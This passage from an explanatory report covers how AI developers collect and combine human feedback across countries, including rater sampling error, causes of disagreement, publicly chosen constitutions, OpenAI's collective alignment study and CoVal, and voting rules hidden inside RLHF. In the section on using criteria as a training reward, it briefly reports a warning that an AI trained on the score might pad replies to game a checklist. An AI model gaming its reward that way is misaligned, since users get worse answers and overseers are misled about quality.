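With 20 raters in each country, the standard error of the difference is about 0.15. A measured difference of 0.20 would then have a 95% interval from about −0.10 to 0.50, so the developer couldn't tell which country objected more. About one in eight studies of this size would find no difference or one in the wrong direction. With 100 raters in each country, the standard error falls to about 0.07 and the interval narrows to between 0.07 and 0.33. To measure the difference to within 0.05, the developer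 would need about 700 raters in each country.

D3CODE's three raters per region would give a standard error of 0.39 in this example, which is too large to judge a single comment. The dataset can still support claims about regions, because random errors largely cancel when researchers average over thousands of comments. Similarly, a rule-compliance model could learn from many jokes, with a few raters each, that people in Region 3 generally object to humour about fasting, but it could not learn much about a joke that provokes an unusual reaction there.

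Comparing countries on many replies also produces false differences. If two countries had identical opinions and a developer compared them on 1,000 replies, about 50 comparisons would still pass the usual 5% test for a real difference. Small groups give noisy results even on broader questions. When Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 people from PRISM, the ranking of the ten best models changed greatly between groups.

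### Why raters disagree

Once sampling error is small enough, the developer can investigate what causes the remaining disagreement. Four causes matter most, and each needs a different response.

| Cause | A rater of the fasting joke might | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | click without reading it | items with an obvious answer, response times, repeated items |
| Misunderstanding the text | miss the point about eating between meals | an "I don't understand" option, a request for a paraphrase |
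| A different reading of the rule | think it covers only insults to God | give some raters a definition and compare |
| Different values | understand everything and find the joke wrong, or harmless | a values questionnaire, written reasons |

Davani's team tried to remove careless raters by mixing five harmless comments, such as "Ditto to everything said here", into the 40 that each person rated. They excluded anyone who marked any of the five as offensive. Someone clicking at random on the five-point scale would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of passing. They also removed people who finished too fast or too slowly and people who gave similar answers throughout.

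Filters like these can remove honest raters too. One of the harmless comments was "Don't be so hard on yourself. Your life will go on." A person could sincerely find that dismissive. A tolerant person could also find nothing offensive in a whole batch, and would then look like somebody who had clicked the same button 35 times. If such people are more common in one country, the filter will distort that country's results. Repeating an item a week later is a fairer test in some ways, but many of OpenAI's grant teams found that public opinion changed frequently, even from day to day, so an inconsistent rater may just have changed their mind. (Fake and automated raters are a separate problem.)

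*Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) asked native Arabic speakers to rate the cultural appropriateness of AI replies from 1 to 5. On each of the 50 most disputed replies, at least one person gave a 1 and another gave a 5. Carelessness doesn't explain these disagreements, since no raters were implausibly quick and the time people spent on a reply had no correlation with the score they gave. Because the 50 replies were selected for extreme disagreement, they don't show how common such splits are.

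Misunderstanding is harder to detect, because raters have to notice it and admit it. D3CODE let raters say that they didn't understand a comment. People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa and in the Sinosphere, the study's name for a group made up of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. The gap more likely reflects how willing people are to admit confusion than how well they understood, since it would be surprising if Americans found English-language comments harder to follow than Vietnamese raters did. If so, some raters guessed, and their guesses were recorded as opinions. Asking raters for a short paraphrase would catch more misunderstandings, though it takes longer.

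To test how much of the disagreement came from raters reading the rule differently, Davani's team gave half the raters a definition of extremely offensive language and let the other half rely on their own. The definition reduced the differences between regions, but most of them remained. The F statistic, which compares variation between regions with variation within them, was about a fifth lower with the definition (15.22) than without it (18.95). The definition contained many words that people interpret differently, such as "rude" and "vulgar", so a more precise one might have reduced the differences further.

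Raters can read the same instruction differently even when they share a nationality. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), language models labelled the same safety data, and every pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the samples. Models don't lose attention as human raters do, so some of this disagreement probably comes from unclear standards, although their training may also have given them different leanings. Asking separate questions can reduce confusion. For *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety test that covers several cultures, annotators first check that a reply is coherent, then judge whether it is safe in the country concerned and whether it is culturally appropriate there. This lets a rater record that a joke is tasteless without also calling it unsafe.

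A precise rule can also hide a disagreement about values. Suppose the developer adds the rule "Teasing people about how they practise their religion counts as disrespect." Most raters in Region 1 would now label the fasting joke a breach because the rule plainly covers it, even though they would still think the joke was fine. The labels would agree, but the raters would now disagree about whether the rule is a good one.

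The companion study measured raters' values with the moral questionnaire. One of its scales, Care, measures concern about harm to others. Raters who scored one point above their country's average on Care gave comments offensiveness scores that were 0.14 higher on average. Purity, which concerns bodily and spiritual contamination, had a smaller effect of 0.05. These effects are modest, given that regional averages ranged from 0.80 to 1.19 on a scale that starts at zero. The questionnaire results are good evidence that values contribute to disagreement, but they account for only a small part of it.

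Expert raters can also disagree, and misunderstanding the material is unlikely to be the reason. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether AI replies were therapeutically appropriate, which the paper attributes to their different clinical frameworks. More training will therefore not always make raters agree, and if it does, it may be because they learned to apply the trainer's values.

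### Variation within and between countries

Most of the difference between raters seems to lie within countries. In the companion study, differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in offensiveness ratings, differences between countries for 2.9%, and differences between regions for 0.7%. Raters agreed only a little more with people from their own region than with people from elsewhere. On a scale like Krippendorff's alpha, agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and from 0.09 to 0.11 across them. Agreement was low partly because the team chose comments likely to divide people.

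The individual share includes more than differences in values. Some people often use the top of a rating scale and others rarely do, so two people who find a comment equally offensive could rate it differently.

The country share probably understates how much countries differ on particular subjects. It measures whether people in one country give higher scores across all the comments, so two countries could have the same average even if one minded jokes about religion and the other minded jokes about parents. In the fasting example, where 10%, 40% and 85% of raters saw a breach, region accounts for 38% of the variance in verdicts. That reply is unusually divisive, and a developer shouldn't expect verdicts on most replies to divide so sharply by region.

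D3CODE includes comments that split the regions. One asked whether growing American support for things like abortion and same-sex marriage "change God's law an iota". Most raters found it offensive in four regions, and most did not in the other four. But with only three raters per region, such splits are weak evidence that the regions differ. If opinion in every region were evenly divided, each region's majority would be a coin toss, and the regions would still split four to four 27% of the time.

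The Moral Machine results are compatible with D3CODE's, though they seem to conflict with them. According to MIT News, the researchers found no marked differences in moral preferences by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion, but they did find western, eastern and southern clusters of countries. Averaging over thousands of people in a country removes most individual variation, so small national differences become easy to see. Two countries can have clearly different averages even when most of their citizens hold views that are common in both.

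Several studies from 2026 also found disagreement inside countries. For *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), two native speakers from each country checked every test item. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether an item sounded natural, they agreed 93% to 98% of the time, but high agreement was likely even by chance because both said yes to more than 90% of items. When they rated how culturally sensitive an item was for their own country, their agreement averaged 0.50 on a similar scale. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a study of child safety, had three people from each country compare pairs of replies using guidelines written for that country. Agreement varied from country to country, and the paper concludes that a country doesn't have a single correct cultural standard.

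The Malaysian study asked 20 people to mark AI replies as acceptable or not, with three people judging three replies to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two replies won majority support. This shows that people often find more than one reply acceptable, which a forced choice would conceal. Chua and colleagues take the result as evidence that Malaysians hold several valid views which a single winning reply would hide, but the figure doesn't show that by itself. Participants accepted 65% of all replies, and if each verdict were an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have two or more replies with majority support.

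A 2024 national youth survey cited by Chua and colleagues is better evidence of division within Malaysia. Young Malaysians were almost evenly divided, 49% to 48%, between keeping privileges for Malays and indigenous groups and treating everyone equally. Among young Malays, 73% favoured keeping the privileges, while 65% of young people in East Malaysia favoured equal treatment. If most of the raters filling Malaysia's quota came from one of these groups, their answers would wrongly suggest a clear national view.

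Recruiting by country is still worthwhile, since some questions divide countries and a sample from one country can't show which ones. But a developer should keep each rater's label and reasons, not only a verdict for each country. The ten raters out of a hundred in Region 1 who objected to the fasting joke may have more in common with the majority in Region 3 than with the other raters in Region 1.

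## Letting the raters write and weigh the rules

A rater who labels a joke as a breach of "Do not be disrespectful about religion" may think the rule is bad, but a compliance label can't record that. A developer can find out what people think of the rules by asking the public to propose them, vote on them, or rate how much each one matters. Researchers have asked people both for general principles that apply to every conversation and for criteria that apply to a single prompt. Either way, the developer still has to turn the answers into something an AI can train on.

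### Principles chosen by vote

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, trained what they believe was the first language model to learn from principles that a public had chosen. They used Polis, an online platform where people vote "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The participants were 1,002 US adults who matched the country's adult population by age, gender, income and geography. The team screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data.

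The researchers started the vote with 21 statements of their own. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The team removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant statements, which left 275. It rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything. That was reasonable, but it meant people could choose only among behaviours the existing training method could produce.

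Software then sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. Grouping people this way, rather than by country, could put objectors to the fasting joke from different regions together. For each statement *s*, the team calculated a measure called group-aware consensus:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

This multiplies the estimated share of each group *g* that agrees. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the result is 0.72. The size of a group doesn't enter the formula, so a large group can't outvote a small one. The team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, so with two groups, a statement could pass only if at least 72.3% of each group agreed with it.

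A cut-off like this keeps out contested statements on both sides of a question. Suppose the three regions were the opinion groups, and people voted as they judged the fasting joke. "The AI may tease people about how they fast" would score 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.15, or about 0.08. "The AI should never tease people about how they fast" would score 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.85, or about 0.03. Neither would pass, so the constitution would have no rule on the subject and the AI would have to rely on its other principles.

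The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". A language model then interpreted the public's principles and applied them using Anthropic's Constitutional AI method. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. This probably explains some of the consensus they found, with a gap of 75 percentage points between the "Agree" and "Disagree" shares on the median statement. It is easier to agree that an AI should be respectful than to agree on whether a particular joke is respectful.

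To test the effect of the public's principles, the team trained two models in the same way, one on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's. About half of the concepts in the two documents overlapped, but the public constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes, and the two models did about equally well on language and mathematics. People who compared the models noticed little difference. The largest gap, on the measure of harm, was 22 Elo points, which corresponds to choosing one model over the other about 53 times in 100.

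The models did behave differently on some contentious questions. When the researchers asked "Was the moon landing faked?", the public model explained why scientists think the landing was real, and the other model refused to answer. On questions of political opinion, however, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the public model refusing more often to give an opinion. The participants had asked for an impartial AI, and most people aren't impartial about politics. A developer therefore shouldn't judge whether an AI follows the public's wishes by checking whether it shares the public's opinions.

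The method weighted all principles equally and left the model to resolve conflicts between them. A later project also collected weights for principles, using data from a study that began by collecting people's reactions to particular replies.

### Comparing public preferences with the Model Spec

OpenAI's collective alignment study of August 2025 compared people's rankings of AI replies with the company's written rules, the *Model Spec* (2025). The *Model Spec* gives each rule a level of authority. Users and outside developers can't override root rules, most of which prohibit serious harms. System, developer and user instructions come next, in that order. Guidelines are at the bottom, and context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks the AI to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing, even without mentioning swearing.

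These levels limit what regional feedback can change. For consumer products such as ChatGPT, OpenAI commits not to let localisation override anything above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. Feedback from Region 3 could perhaps change the default there for jokes about fasting, but not a root rule. OpenAI also warned that it was less likely to adopt public proposals that concerned higher levels of the hierarchy.

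About a third of the study's roughly 1,000 participants lived in the US. The rest lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, Chile, the UK, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants could explain their choices in their native language, but all had to be able to read English.

Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, which OpenAI chose to cover situations where good behaviour is a matter of opinion. Each prompt had four replies. A model wrote three of them to represent different realistic views of the best answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

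OpenAI then built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that read the Model Spec and ranked the same four replies. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and expressing uncertainty. Disagreement was concentrated around the limits of acceptable speech, in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

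The 80% figure may not reflect the Model Spec's influence alone. The ranker had already trained on data related to human preferences, and OpenAI acknowledges that this probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. It might therefore agree with people even where the Model Spec gave no guidance. Having the same model rank the replies without the Model Spec would be a useful control. If agreement stayed close to 80%, the written rules would explain little of it. The average could also hide differences between countries, as pooled verdicts do.

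OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording, and kept the wording that made the ranker agree more with the crowd. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the AI to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read everything if there are many more participants. OpenAI did not ask participants whether they endorsed the final proposals from either method.

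OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the study, describes one adopted change and two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same three outcomes.

| Proposal | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
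| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | It could enable political targeting of individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It matched OpenAI's earlier intentions but needed more research and product work |

In both cases where OpenAI held back, many participants wanted the AI to do more than the company would allow. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for not simply following them. Someone may find a single persuasive message harmless and still object to a campaign that sends a different message to every voter. The study asked about individual replies, so its rankings don't capture that objection. But OpenAI weighed the risk internally when it could have described it to participants and asked them again.

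Persuading OpenAI to change a rule in the Model Spec also doesn't immediately change the AI. OpenAI says that training can lag behind updates to the document. *SpecEval* (2025) reports an outside audit of 16 models against their developers' published rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed them 79% of the time on average, but did worse on avoiding political manipulation, which is close to one of the subjects in dispute. That model is old, and in March 2026 OpenAI reported broad improvements on its own compliance tests.

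### Criteria for each prompt

After ranking the replies to a prompt, participants in OpenAI's study also rated six ready-made criteria for a good reply from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant that the AI should do what the criterion described, a negative rating meant that it should avoid it, and the size of the number showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, which no other participant saw.

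Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the results as a dataset in *CoVal*. They first used language models to remove unusable criteria, such as "Yes" and "be neutral and take a position on one side". That left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. The dataset gives a developer information that rankings alone don't. For example, two people may both prefer the tamer joke to the fasting joke, one because it is funnier and the other because it avoids religion. They would rank the jokes identically but rate "avoid jokes about religion" differently.

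CoVal has a full version, which keeps all the usable criteria, and a core version, which keeps only a few for each prompt. A reply's score on the full version is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{met}} \bar r_i \, n_i^{1/4}}{\text{highest achievable total}}$$

Here *r̄_i* is the average rating of criterion *i*, with its sign, and *n_i* is the number of people who rated it. A reply therefore loses points if it does something people wanted it to avoid. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but the effect is weak, since sixteen raters give a criterion only twice the weight that one would. A request for a joke about fasting might have these criteria:

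| Criterion | Average rating | Raters | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is funny | 6 | 16 | 12 |
| Does not mock people who fast | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| Explains why people fast (one participant's own addition) | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The fasting joke is funny but mocking, so it scores 12 out of 30, or 0.4. A solemn explanation of why people fast isn't funny, but it meets the other two criteria and scores 18 out of 30, or 0.6. Without the participant's own addition, the joke would score 0.6 and the explanation 0.4, so one enthusiastic person has reversed the order. Participants might exaggerate their ratings if they knew this. The formula is defensible because nobody else had the chance to rate that criterion, and many might have liked it. If weight rose in direct proportion to the number of raters, personal additions would hardly count.

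Averaging the ratings hides disagreement too. If half the participants rate "teases people about fasting" at 8 and the other half rate it at −8, the average is zero. The criterion then has no effect on the score, as if nobody cared about it, although the full dataset still records the disagreement.

For the core version, the researchers used language models and human review to rewrite every criterion as something to aim for, merge overlapping criteria, and choose up to four compatible, highly rated ones. About 95% of prompts have four. The score is the share of these criteria that a reply meets, so it doesn't reflect differences in how much people cared about them. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among the participants.

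The prompt "economic advantages of polygyny in rural senegal" shows what can get lost. The full version included three criteria that no reply could satisfy together. One was to stick to economic advantages and leave out moral or religious commentary. Another was to give Islamic context to explain why people there accept the practice, and the third was to point out patriarchal power dynamics and drawbacks for women.

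The core version asks for a neutral and culturally sensitive tone, cited economic advantages, a mention of how polygyny affects gender equality, and simple analogies. The dispute over Islamic context no longer affects the score, because a reply can get full marks with or without it. But requiring a mention of gender equality goes against the wishes of participants who wanted an answer only to the question asked. The analogies conflict with nothing else on the list, which may have helped keep them on it. About 17 people worked on each prompt on average, so the group may well have included nobody who knew rural Senegal.

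Another example casts doubt on whether the core criteria are always compatible. A parent asked for help in talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", without describing those beliefs. One core criterion requires a neutral tone that avoids personal opinions. Another requires the AI to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many parents would regard that as an opinion, even if they shared it. A reply from GPT-5 Thinking received credit for both, although it included a sample script for parents whose faith limits sex to marriage between a man and a woman. Choosing compatible criteria itself requires value judgements, and a language model helped to make them here.

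### How well the scores predict preferences

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new replies to 140 of the prompts. They recruited 982 people, including 685 from the original study and 297 from 31 countries who had not seen the prompts or criteria. For each prompt, a language model produced two rewrites of the reply that the original crowd had liked best. One added criteria from the full version, and the other was meant only to make the reply more helpful and clear. Participants ranked the original reply and both rewrites.

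Participants preferred the reply with the higher CoVal score in a little over 60% of their comparisons between two replies. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking better, ordering 75% of pairs correctly with the full version and 76% with the core version. Guessing would give 50% on either measure. The scores can match the crowd better than they match individuals because people disagree. If 70% of people prefer one reply to another, a higher score for that reply matches the crowd's ranking but not the preferences of the other 30%.

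The scores did worse on the original replies, matching the crowd's order in only 61% of pairs with the full version and 58% with the core version, even though the participants who ranked those replies had also rated the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of replies are too different for a straightforward comparison. One difference that seems important for ethical judgement is that all three follow-up replies were versions of one popular answer, whereas the original replies represented different opinions. The scores may be better at recognising an improvement to a popular answer than at choosing between answers that express opposing values.

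The Model Spec Ranker's 80% agreement on the original replies also looks high beside these figures, though the comparison is rough because the two studies may have measured agreement differently. Still, a model that reads whole replies could plausibly detect things that a count of criteria leaves out.

### Using the criteria as a training reward

OpenAI released CoVal mainly as a diagnostic and research tool, and used it to compare versions of GPT-5. OpenAI's researchers also suggest using it in controlled training experiments, but they don't regard a higher score as always better. They warn that an AI trained to maximise the score might pad its replies to satisfy a checklist, and might amplify biased or harmful criteria.

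To train on the score, a developer would first need criteria for prompts that nobody had rated, since 986 prompts cover very little of what users ask. The developer could train a model to predict the criteria and ratings people would give for a new prompt, much as a rule-compliance model predicts their verdicts. Those predictions would have to be checked against new human ratings, especially from countries that supplied little of the original data. An AI judge would then have to decide whether each reply met each criterion.

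Long lists are another problem. Prompts in the full version have about 15 criteria on average, and a reply that met all of them could be far too long. The developer could penalise length or use the core version, but the core version leaves out some of what minorities wanted.

Some criteria might also conflict with the developer's other rules. In one prompt, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without being sued. Participants gave a negative average rating to the criterion that the AI should comply as long as its advice stayed within the law. A different group might have rated it positively, and training on those ratings would then have rewarded the AI for helping the manager. To prevent this, the developer would need to decide which public preferences can count, and the public would lose some of the power it had gained.

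Small differences in score are another problem. Hitzig and colleagues found that the higher-scoring reply won only slightly more often than chance when the gap was small, and much more reliably when it was large. During reinforcement learning, an AI often produces several similar replies to the same prompt, so many gaps would be small. The developer could ignore gaps below some threshold, but the AI would then learn less from each batch.

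New raters would also have to judge the AI after training. The validation study tested replies that a model had rewritten up to three times to fit the criteria, but reinforcement learning would optimize far more strongly for the score. New ratings would be needed anyway as people's values change, since CoVal's criteria reflect what about a thousand people wanted in 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was still investing in collective alignment, but it gave no results from a new survey.

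## Combining conflicting judgements into one signal

Some of the careful judgements a developer collects from many countries will conflict, but the developer still has to train an AI on them. Ordinary RLHF pools the judgements and fits one reward model to them all. The fitting procedure applies an aggregation rule even if the developer never chooses one.

### The voting rule inside ordinary RLHF

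Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which rule it is. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but doesn't reach the reward model. In a pooled dataset, a rater's identity is hidden context, because the reward model receives the prompt and the replies but no information about who compared them. They proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to such data ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that takes its name from the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. A reply's Borda count is its average win rate:

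$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of candidate replies and *p(a,b)* is the share of raters who prefer *a* to *b*.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. They differentiate the training loss with respect to one reply's score and set the result to zero, which gives

$$\text{average over } b \text{ of } p(a,b) \;=\; \text{average over } b \text{ of } \frac{1}{1+\exp(r_b - r_a)}$$

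The left side is the reply's real win rate, and the right side is the win rate the model predicts for it. The right side is the same increasing function of the score for every reply, so a reply with a higher real win rate must have a higher score.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each reply any score. It also assumes a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best fit exists. Real reward models meet these conditions only roughly, since one neural network has to score every reply to every prompt. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model restricted in this way can put two replies in the wrong order even when every rater agrees which is better. The proof does not establish how often this happens. In a small simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the learned scores agreed closely with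 the Borda count.

Suppose a user asks for a joke, and the candidate responses are the fasting joke (A), the tamer joke (B) and a polite refusal (C). In a new group of raters, 60% rank A first, then B, then C. The other 40% find the fasting joke offensive, so they rank B first, then C, then A.

| Reply | Win rate against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fasting joke | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
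| B, tamer joke | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C, refusal | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B gets the highest score, although a majority of raters put A first. If C's score is 0, the fitted scores are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. The reward model therefore predicts that 42% of raters prefer A to B, but 60% do. Training with a weak drift penalty would magnify the small gap between the two scores. At τ = 0.1, a policy that started with all three replies equally likely would tell B, the tamer joke, about 95% of the time.

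It is debatable whether this is a fault. A is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option head to head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose such an option among the Borda count's known failures. In the rule's defence, 40% of raters put A last and nobody puts B last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count rewards broad acceptability, and that its critics think it favours bland replies over distinctive ones. If the replies are jokes, the compromise seems sensible, because the other 60% lose very little. It seems much worse if A is an accurate answer about a disputed massacre and B is a vague answer that offends nobody.

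### How the other candidates change the winner

Without the refusal, A would beat B by 0.6 to 0.4. No rater's first choice was the refusal, but including it made B the winner, because all the raters preferred B to the refusal and only 60% preferred A to it.

Near-duplicates can change the winner too. Suppose the candidates include four wordings of the fasting joke, and raters have no consistent preference among them. Each wording now has a total of 2.7 and the tamer joke has 2.6, so the fasting joke wins again. Halpern and colleagues expect this problem to be common with language models, whose samples tend to cluster around a few kinds of answer. One remedy is to give less weight to replies that have many close neighbours. The developer then has to define closeness, which can be an ethical decision, such as whether a joke about fasting and a joke about prayer are two versions of one joke.

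Compliance labels largely avoid this problem because raters judge each reply separately. If the 40% say that A broke the rule about religion, and everyone says that B and C followed it, the compliance shares for A, B and C are 0.6, 1 and 1, whatever other replies are in the set. But these labels don't distinguish a good joke from a refusal when both follow the rule. A developer who adds a preference score to tell them apart, as DeepMind did for Sparrow, reintroduces the Borda count.

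### Strength of feeling

A comparison records which reply a rater prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an AI that advises school students about university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government grants for students from poorer families. Their feedback trains the AI to mention the grants less, and the students who need them lose far more than the others gain.

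If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grants and 20% gain 10, mentioning the grants raises the average benefit by 1.2 units, but the response that mentions them still loses the comparison by 80 to 20. A model fitted to numerical ratings by ordinary regression would learn the average benefit. With comparisons alone, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank options correctly by average benefit. They also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Numerical ratings give raters a reason to exaggerate, and the Borda count can also give them a reason to misreport their preferences.

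With only one comparison from each rater, a developer can't distinguish an indifferent population from a deeply divided one, since either can produce a 50–50 result. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater are enough to tell the two apart, under fairly mild assumptions about the structure of preferences. A global project should therefore record which judgements came from the same person, and could ask raters both whether a breach occurred and how serious it is.

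### What social choice theory offers

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should use it to choose rules for combining people's feedback. They expect the result to be fairer and more widely accepted, because more people would have a say. They also expect better feedback on questions of fact, since a diverse group is less likely to overlook something important. Above all, they warn that improvised rules could marginalise whole groups of people.

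They give an example in which 23 people rank three options:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count, with two points for a first place and one for a second, gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20. Instant run-off voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The ranked-pairs method uses head-to-head majorities, which here form a cycle: 12 people to 11 prefer A to B, 13 to 10 prefer B to C, and 15 to 8 prefer C to A. It drops the narrowest majority, A over B, so B wins. Each option therefore wins under one of three well-known rules, even though everyone's rankings stay the same.

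The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can avoid all such problems. He asked for a rule that:

- works for any set of individual rankings
- always produces a complete and consistent group ranking
- ranks one option above another whenever everyone does
- orders any two options using only people's preferences between those two

When there are at least three options, the only rules that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which the group ranking always follows one person's strict preferences. The Borda count breaks the fourth condition, as the refusal showed. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that developers should relax that condition, which leaves many methods to choose from. Developers can't use the theorem to determine which of these methods is best for ethical judgements.

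Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, so it doesn't directly apply to compliance labels. But Conitzer and colleagues point out that combining yes-or-no judgements can also produce contradictions. Suppose a joke breaks a rule if it both mocks somebody and targets a religious practice. Rater 2 thinks the fasting joke mocks a man for cheating, not for fasting, and Rater 3 thinks it is about fasting but affectionate.

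| | Mocks somebody | Targets a religious practice | Breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A developer will record a breach if it asks raters about the two parts separately, but not if it asks only for an overall verdict. Breaking a rule into smaller questions, as rubrics do, can therefore change the outcome even if every rater is consistent.

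When majorities form a cycle, a developer can also choose among the replies at random. A maximal lottery sets the probabilities so that no other way of choosing would beat it on average, weighting each head-to-head result by its margin. For the 23 people above, it picks B 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%. If one option beats all the others, as the fasting joke did among the 60% and 40% groups, the lottery always picks it.

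Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy towards such a lottery by making the policy compete with earlier versions of itself. Halpern and colleagues argue from theory that, when each rater supplies one comparison and choices closely track preferences, the method's worst-case loss of average satisfaction is about as small as any rule can achieve. The worst-case loss for ordinary RLHF without the drift penalty is at least about twice as large. The difference may be much smaller on ordinary datasets.

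Most voting theory also assumes a fixed list of candidates. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that a language model can produce a vast range of related replies, and that the model changes while the developer collects data. A voting rule that has good properties when people choose among three jokes may lose them when a reward model has to generalise to jokes that nobody judged.

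### Ways to combine compliance labels

A developer can combine the same compliance labels in several ways. For the fasting joke, the share of raters who said it followed the rule was 0.90 in Region 1, 0.60 in Region 2 and 0.15 in Region 3. In the table, *y* is one rater's label (1 for followed, 0 for broken), *n* is the number of labels, *p_g* is the share in region *g*, and *w_g* is the weight the developer gives that region.

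| Aggregation rule | Formula | Signal for the fasting joke |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if more than half of the labels are 1, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Keep every label | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i$ | 0.55 |
| Combine separate group predictions | $\sum_g w_g\,p_g$ | 0.66 with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 |
| Use the worst-off group | $\min_g p_g$ | 0.15 |

**Majority vote** protects the signal from a few careless raters, and works well when everyone applies the same standard. But it treats a 55–45 split the same as unanimity, so the joke gets full marks and Region 3's objection disappears. It also changes the result for comparisons. Halpern and colleagues show that taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example with 60% and 40%, A wins two contests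 and B wins one, so A now comes first. The developers of many prominent systems have used majority vote to remove noise, and may not have thought of it as changing the voting rule.

**Keeping every label** preserves how close the vote was and doesn't require the developer to know anything about the raters. But whoever supplies the most labels has the most influence. If Region 1 supplied 700 labels and the other regions 100 each, the signal would rise from 0.55 to 0.78.

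**Separate group predictions** protect small groups from being swamped in this way, because the developer sets the weights explicitly. This requires more labels, since each group has to supply enough to train on. The developer also has to choose the groups and their weights, and so decide whom the signal should represent. The formula works only if everyone belongs to exactly one group, so a developer can't add a prediction for women to a prediction for Region 3. The developer also needs to check the prediction for each group, because errors can cancel out in the total. Wu and Bodhwani describe two equally large groups in which 80% and 20% of people choose an option. A model that swaps the two figures still predicts the overall share of 50% correctly.

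**Maximising the worst-off group's score** is the approach of *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), which borrows the egalitarian principle that a society should raise its lowest level of welfare. It trains the policy π to maximise

$$\min_{u} F_u(\pi) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

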